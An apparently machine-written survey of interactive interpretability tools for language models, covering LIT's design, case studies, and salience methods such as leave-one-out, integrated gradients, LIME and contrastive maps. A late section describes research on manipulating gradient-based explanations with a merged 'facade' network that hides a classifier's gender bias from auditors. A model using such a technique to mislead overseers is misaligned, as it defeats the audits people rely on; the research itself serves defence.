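# Interactive tools for probing and explaining language models, and for retrieving similar training examples

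## What the tools are for and the ideas they rest on

An interactive interpretability tool is software with a visual interface in which a user tests a machine-learning model and sees each result within seconds. A session usually starts in a browser, where the user loads a language model (a program that takes text as input) and a set of texts. The user picks a text, reads the model's prediction, looks at which words influenced it, then changes a word and sees whether the prediction changes. Some tools also search the model's training texts for those most similar to the one on screen. Each text in the tool (or pair of texts, if the task needs two), together with its correct label if it has one, is called a datapoint.

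Most users of these tools are developers and researchers. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) write in *The What-If Tool* that they first had journalists, activists and civil society groups in mind as well. But using such a tool requires a trained model and a dataset, and in practice the audience was people with some machine-learning experience.

### From text to probabilities

Given the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of", a language model first splits it into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a widely studied model, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" alone, and other models split text differently (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every vector, partly by using the vectors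 of other tokens, so by the upper layers the vector for "of" can carry information about the Colosseum. A token's vector at a given layer is called a representation, or hidden state. The model uses the last layer's vector for the final token to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. "Rome" should have one of the highest probabilities.

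A text generator repeats this computation for every token of a translation, summary or chat reply, each time picking a token and appending it to the input. A classifier uses much the same machinery but outputs probabilities for a short, fixed list of labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for sentiment. A classifier makes one prediction per datapoint, but a generated paragraph contains hundreds, so a user who wants an explanation has to choose which of them to ask about.

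A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it transforms vectors. Training sets them using a collection of texts called the training set. Developers keep a separate evaluation set to measure how well the model does on texts it has not learned from. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, and the gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Interpretability tools instead compute the gradient for the vectors of the input tokens, where a large gradient at a word suggests that the prediction is sensitive to that word.

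An embedding is a vector that represents a token or a whole text, so we can also measure the similarity between texts by comparing their embeddings. The ordinary distance between the vectors (1, 2) and (4, 6) is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. The same formula works for vectors with thousands of entries, and a common alternative compares only their directions. Embeddings may come from the model under study or from a separate encoder. A separate encoder may place different texts close together than the model does, so its distances don't necessarily reflect similarity in the model.

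### Natural language inference

Several of the experiments on these tools use one task, natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis is definitely true if the premise is, "contradiction" means it is definitely false, and "neutral" means it might be either.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which is built from photo captions. Crowd workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote one new sentence for each label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral and "The pets are sitting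 on a couch" as a contradiction. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. The development set (for checks while building a model) and the test set have 10,000 pairs each, and the rest form the training set.

Having both sentences describe the same scene removes an ambiguity. The premise "a boat sank in the Pacific" and the hypothesis "a boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat. Annotators still disagree about some pairs. Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels for each of about 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five labels matched for 98% of these pairs, but all five matched for only 58%. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling woman in a costume holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes her as a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. If a model's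 label for such a pair differs from the majority's, it isn't necessarily unreasonable.

### What users ask, and why accuracy does not answer it

People use these tools to answer roughly four questions: why the model made a particular prediction, where it performs badly, what happens if the input changes, and which training examples resemble a given case. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes software built around versions of the first three, and one of its worked cases also examines the training data.

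In practice, a single debugging session can involve several of these questions. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) follows an analyst who is debugging a German-to-English translation model. The source sentence is about journeys that begin when it gets dark in the streets, but the model omits *dunkel* ("dark") and returns "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets". The analyst retrieves the twenty training states closest to the model's representation of *dunkel*. Most are similar uses of the same word, so the model seems to have read it properly. A second lookup, for the states from which the model writes the English words, finds neighbours that lead to "dark", "darker" or "darkness", so that stage looks sound as well. The link between the German word and the right place in the English sentence is also strong. At the point of failure, the model gives "to"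 a slightly higher probability than "dark", and the search procedure, which keeps only a handful of candidate translations at each step, has never kept one containing "dark". The analyst tests a repair by clicking on "dark" to force it in, and the model then produces the correct translation. The retrieved examples played a modest part, suggesting that the fault lay neither in reading the German nor in writing the English. The analyst found the likely cause by inspecting the candidate translations that the search had kept. The tool's builders chose this case themselves, so it doesn't show how often such sessions succeed.

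Accuracy, the share of evaluation datapoints that a model labels correctly, helps with none of this. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that computing it takes only the predictions and the correct labels. Two models that reach the same answers for different reasons therefore get the same score. Lipton retells how a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Patients with asthma had died less often in the records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. The model's prediction would count as correct on a test set from the same records, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would take away the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

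SNLI itself had a problem of this kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the test set correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had taken shortcuts. They often wrote contradictions by using words like "nobody" and "no" or describing someone as sleeping, and they added reasons and purposes to neutral sentences. The researchers then split the test set into "easy" pairs, which the classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three strong models of the time scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its score on the hard pairs was still far better than chance, so it was doing more than spotting stock words, but the overall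 score alone doesn't show the gap between easy and hard pairs.

The average can also make two models look more alike than they are. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, wrote batches of simple test sentences, each aimed at one linguistic skill, and ran them on sentiment classifiers built from BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that many researchers used at the time. On a standard set of film reviews the classifiers scored 92.7% and 94.8%. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the BERT classifier failed 84.8% of the time and the RoBERTa one 7.2%. (Some of the other failure rates look worse than they are. Both classifiers failed over 95% of the tests in which a negated neutral sentence should stay neutral, but they had learned only "positive" and "negative", and "neutral" meant a probability in the middle third.)

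Tenney and colleagues tested how their BERT classifier handled negation by computing its accuracy on the 56 film-review datapoints containing "not", and it got every one right. It may not be the same trained model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, but the two results together suggest that accuracy on 56 sentences of one kind is weak evidence of how a model handles negation in general.

Looking only at errors can also mislead. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, surveyed ten papers with manual error analyses and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, often under 5% of the total. They then tested a common suspicion about BiDAF, a model that answers questions by marking a span in a passage, which was that other names or numbers of the same type as the answer distract it. They searched the whole dataset and found 192 errors that fitted, 5.7% of all the model's errors. But the model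 was exactly right 79% of the time when the answer was a name, date or similar item and the passage held a potential distractor, compared with 68% overall. When the researchers replaced the distractor with a meaningless symbol in the 192 failures, 48% of the answers became correct, 23% stayed on the same spot and 29% moved to another wrong one. Distractors therefore cause some errors, but they are not the special weakness people had suspected. To learn this, the researchers had to count successes as well as failures and deliberately change the input.

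### A short history

The first tools of this type served particular kinds of network. Strobelt and other researchers built a viewer for recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a running state along, before turning to translation with Seq2Seq-Vis in 2018. More general tools followed in 2019. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) put gradient-based word highlighting and automatic word swaps into a browser for six types of language task, and Errudite added searches over whole groups of errors. The What-If Tool, released as a preprint in 2019 and published in a journal in 2020, does not use the model's internals. A user edits a datapoint, which can be tabular, image or text data, and compares the outputs. Its makers at Google found that language needed more than this, and in November 2020 Wexler and Tenney (2020) announced a successor in *The Language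 Interpretability Tool (LIT)* that combines word highlighting, metrics and edited inputs in one workbench.

The field was growing quickly by then. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, counted 143 papers from 2016 to 2022 on visual tools that work with a model's data, 81 of them specific to deep learning. The tools of 2025 and 2026 deal mostly with large generative models, and many are meant for people who do not write code. Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025), in *KnowThyself*, replaced the dashboard with a chat window. A language model rewrites the user's question, a router sends it to a suitable analysis module, and the user gets a visualisation with commentary. *AnimatedLLM* (2026) presents text generation as an animation for lay users. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, used an image-reading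 model to write plain-language explanations of technical charts. In PatchLens, from November 2026, the user drags a hidden state from one prompt's run into another's and sees "Rome" change to "Paris". The practical obstacle for these tools is model size. A browser can run only a small model, so tool builders use one, play back precomputed results or, as Lincroft and colleagues did, run the model on remote machines.

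### Explanation by example, and faithfulness

Explaining a prediction by pointing to similar cases is older than all of these tools. Lipton credits the method to Caruana and colleagues in 1999. A trained network processes a new datapoint, and the method records both the prediction and the values in a hidden layer. It then finds the k examples whose hidden-layer values are closest and shows them to the user. The explanation takes the form "this tumour is malignant because, to the model, it looks a lot like these other tumours". Lipton compares this to doctors who cite case studies in support of a treatment. As training sets grew, finding close vectors quickly among millions became an important computing problem.

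Lipton classes explanation by example as a post-hoc method, one that draws information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works, and warns that such methods can produce plausible but misleading accounts. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge might read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, find the attached explanation sensible, and assume it shows how the model reached the prediction.

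Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already knew how the model reasons would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is pointless to demand perfect faithfulness, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. They propose assessing how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

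Retrieved training examples fit this scheme a little awkwardly. If the distances come from the model's own hidden states, the neighbours do reflect the model's computation, because it represents the two texts similarly at that layer. But this similarity doesn't show whether the old example helped to produce the new prediction. Estimating that requires other methods, such as influence functions, which approximate how an output would change if a training example had been left out of training.

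## How an interactive workbench is built and used

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) is a convenient example of a workbench because Google published its code in 2020 and its makers have documented most of it. A Python server holds the models, the datasets and the code that computes explanations, and a web page in the user's browser shows the results. The page consists of panels called modules, each with one job, such as listing the datapoints or colouring the words of a sentence by their importance.

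### What happens after a click

Suppose a user has loaded a sentiment classifier with a set of film reviews and clicks on one review in the data table. The click updates a shared record of the user's selection, which every other module monitors. The *Frontend Developer Guide* from PAIR, the Google research group that built LIT, explains that a module depending on the selected datapoint registers a function that runs whenever the selection changes. For example, one module displays salience maps, which colour each word by its estimated importance to the prediction, and its function sends the review to the server and requests the scores.

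According to PAIR's *LIT Python API*, the server keeps no record of what the user is looking at, but it caches the model's predictions. Running a large model on every click would make the page slow. LIT therefore expects predictions for the whole dataset when the page loads, as PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, so when the user clicks a loaded review, its prediction is normally already in the cache. A newly typed sentence isn't cached yet, so the server has to run the model on it.

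The server then passes the review, the model and the stored prediction to an interpreter, which is LIT's name for any component that takes datapoints and a model and returns some output. A salience interpreter returns a score for each token, while other interpreters summarize a whole group of datapoints. The server sends the scores back to the browser, where the module checks whether the user has clicked on something else in the meantime. If so, it discards the scores so they don't appear under the wrong review. Otherwise it stores them and the browser redraws the panel.

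Some salience methods are slow because they run the model many times for a single explanation, so each method has an "autorun" checkbox. A user who clears it can browse quickly and request the slow explanation only for a review that seems worth the wait.

### How modules fit different models

Language models vary widely in their inputs and outputs. One takes a single text and returns two probabilities, another takes a premise and a hypothesis, and a third writes a summary. To handle this variety, LIT requires every dataset and model to come with a "spec", a list of its fields and their types.

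PAIR's worked example uses natural language inference. The dataset's spec lists a premise and a hypothesis (both natural-language text), a label with three allowed values, and a genre. One datapoint has the premise "Buffet and a la carte available", the hypothesis "It has a buffet", the label "entailment" and the genre "travel". The model's input spec lists only the premise and the hypothesis. The dataset supplies both, so LIT accepts the model for use with this dataset. The model never receives the genre, but the user can still group results by it.

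The model's output spec has one field, a list of probabilities for the three labels in a fixed order. The model returns 0.967, 0.024 and 0.009 for the buffet pair. The spec also links this field to the dataset's label field, so any component that measures accuracy can find the correct answer. An interpreter can work out that the predicted label is "entailment" and that it is correct, without dataset-specific code.

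Each module in the browser has a function that reads the specs and decides whether the module should appear. A developer who wants more displays makes the model return more fields. PAIR's *Components and Features* sets out what each display needs, and the main cases are these:

| What the model provides | What LIT can then show |
|---|---|
| A probability for each label | Predictions, a confusion matrix, accuracy, and salience maps from LIME, a method that needs only the outputs |
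| One embedding per datapoint | The embedding projector |
| Tokens, with a gradient for each | A salience map based on the size of the gradients |
| Tokens, gradients and token embeddings | A salience map that also separates words raising the prediction from words lowering it |
| All of these, and it accepts altered embeddings as input | Integrated gradients, a more elaborate salience method |
| Attention weights (how strongly each token draws on each other token) | An attention display for every layer |

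The spec describes only the form of the data, and the developer decides what the data means. For the gradient-based maps, the developer chooses which output to take the gradient of, typically the score of the predicted label for a classifier. Two models could pass the same check and fill the same panel with gradients of different quantities, so anyone comparing their maps needs to know which gradient each developer computed. LIT can also validate the data at startup, on the first datapoint of each dataset, on a 5% sample or on everything, but this only tests whether the values match their declared types.

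The arrangement does let outsiders connect their own software. TransformerLens, a separate open-source library for studying the internals of language models, includes an adapter that declares its outputs in LIT's format. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.lit.model module*, a few lines of Python can load GPT-2 and pass its token predictions, layer embeddings, attention patterns and gradients to LIT's displays. If nobody can run the model live, a developer can substitute a table of stored predictions. The user can then browse the results but can't edit a text and see a new prediction.

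### The linked modules

A LIT user can select one datapoint or hundreds. The whole set is called the current selection, and one member of it is the primary selection. Modules that deal with a single text, such as the datapoint editor and the salience maps, show the primary selection, while the metrics table covers the whole set. PAIR's *UI Guide* describes several ways to make a selection.

The data table lists every datapoint and lets the user search by word, text pattern or numerical range. The embedding projector draws each datapoint as a dot in three dimensions, and the user can draw a loop around a cluster to select it. LIT compresses embeddings that may have hundreds of entries down to three numbers, using a standard method (PCA or UMAP). Three numbers can't preserve all the original distances, so a cluster in the plot is a reason to read its texts but not enough to support a conclusion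 about the model. A confusion matrix counts the datapoints for each combination of correct and predicted label, and clicking on a cell selects the datapoints it counts. If two models are loaded, the user can put one model's predictions on each axis and click on a cell to select datapoints on which they disagree.

The user can name any selection and save it as a slice. The metrics table then shows accuracy, or whatever measure suits the task, for the full dataset, the current selection and each saved slice. It can also split the data by a field such as genre or label.

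To compare two datapoints side by side, the user pins one of them. Several modules then appear twice, with the pinned text in one copy and the newly selected text in the other. This is most useful after an edit. LIT always keeps the original datapoint and adds the edited text as a new one, directly below it in the data table. The new datapoint may need a different label. If someone changes "this movie is good" to "this movie is terrible" but leaves the label as positive, the metrics table will count a correct prediction of negative as an error.

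Linked modules help users avoid reading too much into a single text. Wexler and Tenney show a review that a classifier got wrong, with a salience map on which "laughable" seems to push the score towards positive. The fault could be general or specific to that sentence. To check, a LIT user can search the data table for "laughable", select all the matches and read the accuracy for that group in the metrics table. With separate programs the user would have to move the data from one to the next, and Tenney and colleagues estimate that switching tools or adapting research code can take days. But a user who can check small slices of the data this easily may try many of them, and a few will show poor accuracy by chance, so a slice found by browsing is worth testing again on fresh data.

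### Two case studies

Tenney and colleagues searched the development set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences, and found 56 that contained "not". Their BERT classifier made no errors on these. To examine whether the model was robust, they picked out one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The salience maps suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important to the prediction.

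A salience map is only an estimate, so they tested it by editing the review. Removing "not" left "It's the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", and the prediction changed to strongly positive. They then restored "not" and replaced "ultimate" with "worst". The model scored "It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie" as mildly positive, roughly as a person would read it. The first edit shows that "not" made a difference to this prediction. The second makes it unlikely that the model simply counts "not" as a negative word, since a sentence containing it came out positive.

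That is good evidence about one review. For the group, zero errors in 56 sentences is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5% on sentences of the same kind. Searching for "not" also misses "never", "hardly" and the "wasn't" in Ribeiro and colleagues' test sentences. A fuller test in LIT would have added the contractions and made similar edits across the whole slice.

The other case study is about gender bias, where a group of examples is much more informative than any single one. Tenney and colleagues tested a coreference resolution model, which decides which person or thing a pronoun refers to, on the Winogender dataset. Each example has a pronoun and two people it might refer to, one named by an occupation, such as "technician", and the other by a role, such as "customer". In "The technician told the customer that she had finished the repair", "she" refers to the technician,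 but a model that associates technicians with men may choose the customer.

Comparing two examples side by side shows whether the pronoun affects the model's choice in that instance. To see how common the problem was, the researchers used a plot of the share of women in each occupation, based on US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, to select occupations in which women make up less than 25% of workers. They then split the results in the metrics table by the pronoun's gender and by the correct answer. When the correct answer was the occupation, the model resolved 83% of male pronouns correctly and 37.5% of female pronouns.

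Splitting the results by correct answer matters because a model that tends to link "she" to the customer will be wrong when the technician is the answer but right when the customer is. Averaging over both kinds of sentence would have partly cancelled out these effects and made the gap between male and female pronouns look smaller. Tenney and colleagues don't give the number of sentences behind each percentage, and such a narrow selection from a test set may be small. A gap of 45.5 percentage points is still hard to dismiss, and it runs in the direction of the stereotype. It shows that the model behaves differently for male and female pronouns, but doesn't trace the difference to the training data or to any part of the network.

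Tenney and colleagues' remaining case study, on an error in a generated summary, relies on retrieving similar training examples.

### Limits, and the alternatives

Tenney and colleagues acknowledged limits in the first version of LIT. The interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once, enough for the SNLI development set but not for the roughly 550,000 pairs in the training set. For larger datasets, they pointed to offline tools, which compute metrics in bulk without an interactive display. LIT was also meant for evaluating trained models and was of little direct use for monitoring a model during training.

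Their other limit is that the developer has to write the code that computes gradients. LIT is designed to support any model that can run from Python, so it has no information about how a given model is built and can't compute gradients itself. Integrated gradients needs the most code, because the method feeds altered embeddings into the model and many models have no entry point for them. The simplest displays need only a short script that loads the data and returns predictions.

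AllenNLP Interpret, by contrast, was tightly integrated with AllenNLP, a software framework for language models, so its explanation methods could access a model's internals more easily. But it concentrated on explaining one datapoint at a time. A user who noticed something odd in a highlighted sentence had to use something else to find out how often it happened.

Errudite was strong in this area, with a small language for describing groups of errors and rewriting texts, and the ability to apply both to a whole dataset. Tenney and colleagues regard it as the tool most similar to LIT, but consider LIT more flexible because they designed it so that developers could add new tasks, displays and ways of generating text. The What-If Tool also combined group metrics with edited inputs, but it had no view of a model's internals and handled only classification and regression (predicting a number),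 not text generation. These comparisons come from LIT's developers, some of whom also built the What-If Tool, and are based on lists of features, so they don't show whether people find more faults with one tool than with another.

### LIT since 2020

PAIR announced LIT version 0.5 on its mailing list on 6 December 2022 and renamed the tool so that the L stands for "Learning", because it had come to cover images and tables as well as text. That version also performs better with up to 100,000 examples, according to PAIR's *Releases*. PAIR now says LIT comfortably handles between 10,000 and 100,000 examples, depending on the server and the user's computer, although the embedding projector may be slow on older machines beyond a few thousand. For tabular data, PAIR now presents LIT as a replacement for the What-If Tool.

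LIT added support for generative models in version 1.1. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes how the design was adapted. The server computes salience on demand because the user chooses which tokens to ask about. It handles requests to generate a response to a prompt, split a text into tokens, and compute salience for chosen tokens in a response. To compute salience, the server feeds the model the finished response instead of having it generate a new one, and takes gradients for the selected tokens. If the user edits the prompt, LIT generates a new response and then computes salience for that. The server caches results, and the page stays usable while it waits for a reply.

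LIT has ready-made support for GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, all of which have weights that anyone can download. The method needs gradients, so it can't explain a model whose provider returns only text. PAIR also concedes that LIT's features for text generation are less mature than those for classification and regression.

Development has since stopped or nearly stopped. Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024) dates the latest release, 1.3.1, to 20 December 2024. On 1 December 2026, *GitHub / PAIR-code/lit committers*, a page from the open-source project tracker ecosyste.ms, showed no changes to the code in the past year. It also showed that three of the project's 39 contributors to date had made 58% of the changes. The project's front page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, still describes active development by a small team.

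People still install it. ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp* counted 6,641 downloads in the month before the same date, though such counts usually include automated installations. In June 2026, Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* still recommended the tool to developers working with Gemma. Version 1.3.1 requires a version of NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays, older than 2.0, so it can't share an installation with software that needs a newer one. The default server has no access controls, so anyone who knows its address can read the loaded data and query the models.

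## Showing which input words mattered

LIT, by Tenney and colleagues, offers several ways to compute a salience map. These methods require different amounts of computation and often highlight different words.

### Four ways to score a word

Leave-one-out is the most direct method. The tool removes one word, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the original prediction falls. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, define the score of word i as

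score(i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

where x is the text, y is the predicted label and f is the model's probability for that label. Suppose a classifier reads the review "Not a dull moment" and gives "positive" a probability of 0.90. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Word removed | Remaining text | Probability of "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not | a dull moment | 0.15 | 0.75 |
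| a | Not dull moment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| dull | Not a moment | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| moment | Not a dull | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The scores add up to 1.26, more than the whole probability, because each score for "not" and "dull" includes the two words' joint effect. In "a superb, moving film", either adjective may be enough for a confident prediction, in which case removing one changes little and both score close to zero. The method needs one run for the full text and one more for each word, so it is slow on long documents. A common variant, occlusion, masks or replaces a token instead of deleting it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares occlusion with other methods on six language models.

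Gradient times embedding estimates the effect of removing a word without actually removing it. If the output kept changing at the rate the gradient gives until the word's embedding vᵢ reached zero, it would fall by

score(i) = (gradient of f at vᵢ) · vᵢ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. One run forward through the network and one backward give the scores for every word, which makes this much cheaper than leave-one-out. A simpler version uses only the size of the gradient, so it can't separate words that support the prediction from words that count against it.

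The estimate fails where the output levels off. For example, suppose a toy model has a single input number v and the output f(v) = 1 − (1 − v)². The output rises from 0 at v = 0 to 1 at v = 1, where the gradient is zero. The input therefore scores zero at v = 1, even though setting v to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a blank baseline x₀, usually embeddings made up of zeros, to the real input x. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the formula as

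Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the toy model the average gradient is 1, so the input gets a score of 1, which is the full change. For smooth functions the scores always add up to f(x) − f(x₀), a property called completeness. In practice the tool takes a limited number of steps along the path, each with its own forward and backward run. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) used 20 steps on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

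Completeness can fail badly on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks switches abruptly along the path, and the gradient doesn't capture these jumps. On one such model, OLMoE-1B-7B, Nguyen found that the scores differed from the true change by a median of 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the error at 200 steps to 17%.

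LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the model on each and fits a simple model to the results:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if a copy still has word i and 0 if it doesn't. LIME fits the weights that minimise the sum of πₖ(f(xₖ) − g(zₖ))² over all copies, usually with a penalty for using many words. The factor πₖ makes copies closer to the original count for more. The fitted weight wᵢ becomes the word's score. The model's confidence falls on copies of "a superb, moving film" that lack both adjectives, so LIME can credit both words, which leave-one-out fails to do. LIME needs one model run per copy, often hundreds for one map, and a second map of the same text may differ a little because the copies are random.

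### Maps for generated text

Each token of a generated reply has its own map, so a 200-token reply has 200 maps. The input for each token includes the reply tokens before it, so its map can assign importance to those as well.

Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". For "noir", an ordinary map gives much of the credit to "Le chien est", since those words help predict what kind of word comes next. If a user wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from, the tool can hold the French words fixed and divide the credit among the prompt tokens only, which produces a map that points to "black".

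Nguyen ran integrated gradients on OLMoE's short answers to 120 factual questions. Tokens that only mark the format of the chat received 36% of the credit, the model's own earlier tokens 29%, the question 25%, and the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question) 10%. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed, nearly half of the five top-scoring prompt tokens changed.

Such a map shows only which tokens helped to predict the next one, so a user can easily misread it. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the map for that fact highlights mostly the summary's own preceding words. The source document may have shaped those words, but the user may conclude that it had nothing to do with the error.

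*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (December 2025) traces this indirect influence from a later token through the earlier generated tokens and back to the prompt. It reports that, on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the traced maps beat the single-token maps in all 40 tests of faithfulness, by 11% on average.

A tool can explain an output token's raw score, its probability or the logarithm of that probability, and this choice affects which prompt tokens appear to matter most. In Nguyen's experiment, the three resulting rankings of prompt tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two tools can therefore show different maps for the same output token because of a setting that neither displays.

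### Why one word and not another

Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary map tends to highlight "from", the word just before. That is reasonable, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit as well. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, ask instead why the model chose one word over a named alternative. They compute the gradient of the difference between the two words' scores:

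score(i) = (gradient of [q(chosen) − q(alternative)] at vᵢ) · vᵢ

Against "crying", the map highlights "dog". Against "walking", it highlights "stop", which makes a word for unwanted behaviour more likely.

They tested the idea on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines which word is correct. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, ordinary maps did not always find the deciding word better than random scores did. Contrastive maps usually beat random scores, and in most cases their advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction.

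*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies contrastive maps to the mistakes of recent Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks. The method, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the difference between two scores and passes shares of it back through the network, layer by layer, to the input tokens. Asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without any commas, the smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. In that model's map, the word "commas" in the instruction hardly counted against the comma, but in a larger Qwen3 model's map it clearly did.

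The maps showed a recognisable cause in most of the instruction-following, agent and coding cases studied. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained, even after the researchers traced the scores through the internal layers. The researchers judged by eye whether a map explained an error, so these results partly measure how convincing the maps looked. A second experiment gives firmer support, because masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to turn the model away from the wrong token.

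However, Tan and colleagues included only errors that replacing a single token would fix, which made up between 17% and 41% of the failures on each benchmark. The method is less useful when an error builds up over many steps.

### Reasons to distrust a map

Leave-one-out and gradient maps both depend on the model's confidence, which is a poor measure of how much evidence the model has. Neural networks are often more confident than their accuracy justifies, and some give highly confident predictions on meaningless text. To see how this affects salience maps, Wallace and colleagues took positive film reviews containing "great" and replaced that word with phrases like "terribly wonderful". This gave 66 sentences in which "terribly" means "very".

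Wallace and colleagues ranked the words of each sentence from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 with gradients and 1.68 with leave-one-out, so it was nearly always the most negative word or close to it. Its average rank was 7.9 when they replaced confidence with the share of similar training examples that belonged to the predicted class. They treat the first two results as failures of the maps. But the leave-one-out map may accurately show that the classifier misunderstands the word, since the classifier did become more confident when "terribly" was removed.

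Salience methods also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5. It argues that many such disagreements are expected because the methods measure different things. In the toy model above, gradient times embedding gives 0 and removing the input gives 1, and both figures are correct. A disagreement is informative only if both methods explain the same output number, use the same baseline and alter the input in the same way.

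Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small "facade" network to give all labels roughly equal probability but have very large gradients at chosen words, such as "the" and "of". They then merged it with an ordinary BERT classifier by combining the weights and adding the outputs. The facade barely affected the merged model's predictions but dominated its gradients.

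For sentiment, the merged model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. A stop word (a very common word like "the") scored highest in 13.9% of the original's gradient maps and 97.2% of the merged model's. With integrated gradients, the figure stayed at 10.0%, because the facade's output hardly changes between the blank baseline and the real text, so its contributions along the path must add up to almost zero. But the integrated gradients figure rose to 46.7% when the researchers also trained the original classifier to have small gradients.

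They then hid the gender bias of a classifier they had trained to tell surgeons from physicians. Its training biographies deliberately included few female surgeons or male physicians. In the original classifier's gradient maps, pronouns like "he" and "her" scored 15% above the average word, and after the merger they scored 56% below it. Integrated gradients still gave the pronouns high scores. The trick doesn't work on LIME, which uses no gradients, although other researchers have fooled LIME in other ways.

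The attack requires control of the model, so it matters most when an outside auditor relies on maps of someone else's model, and less when developers are debugging their own classifiers. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible.

### Testing a map against the model

Researchers have responded to these objections by testing the maps. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring words first and measures how quickly the prediction changes. An insertion test starts without the words and restores them in the same order. In Nguyen's experiment on OLMoE, integrated gradients beat a random order for 91% of the generated tokens in deletion tests and 78% in insertion tests. The ranking was useful even though the scores did not add up as they should in theory.

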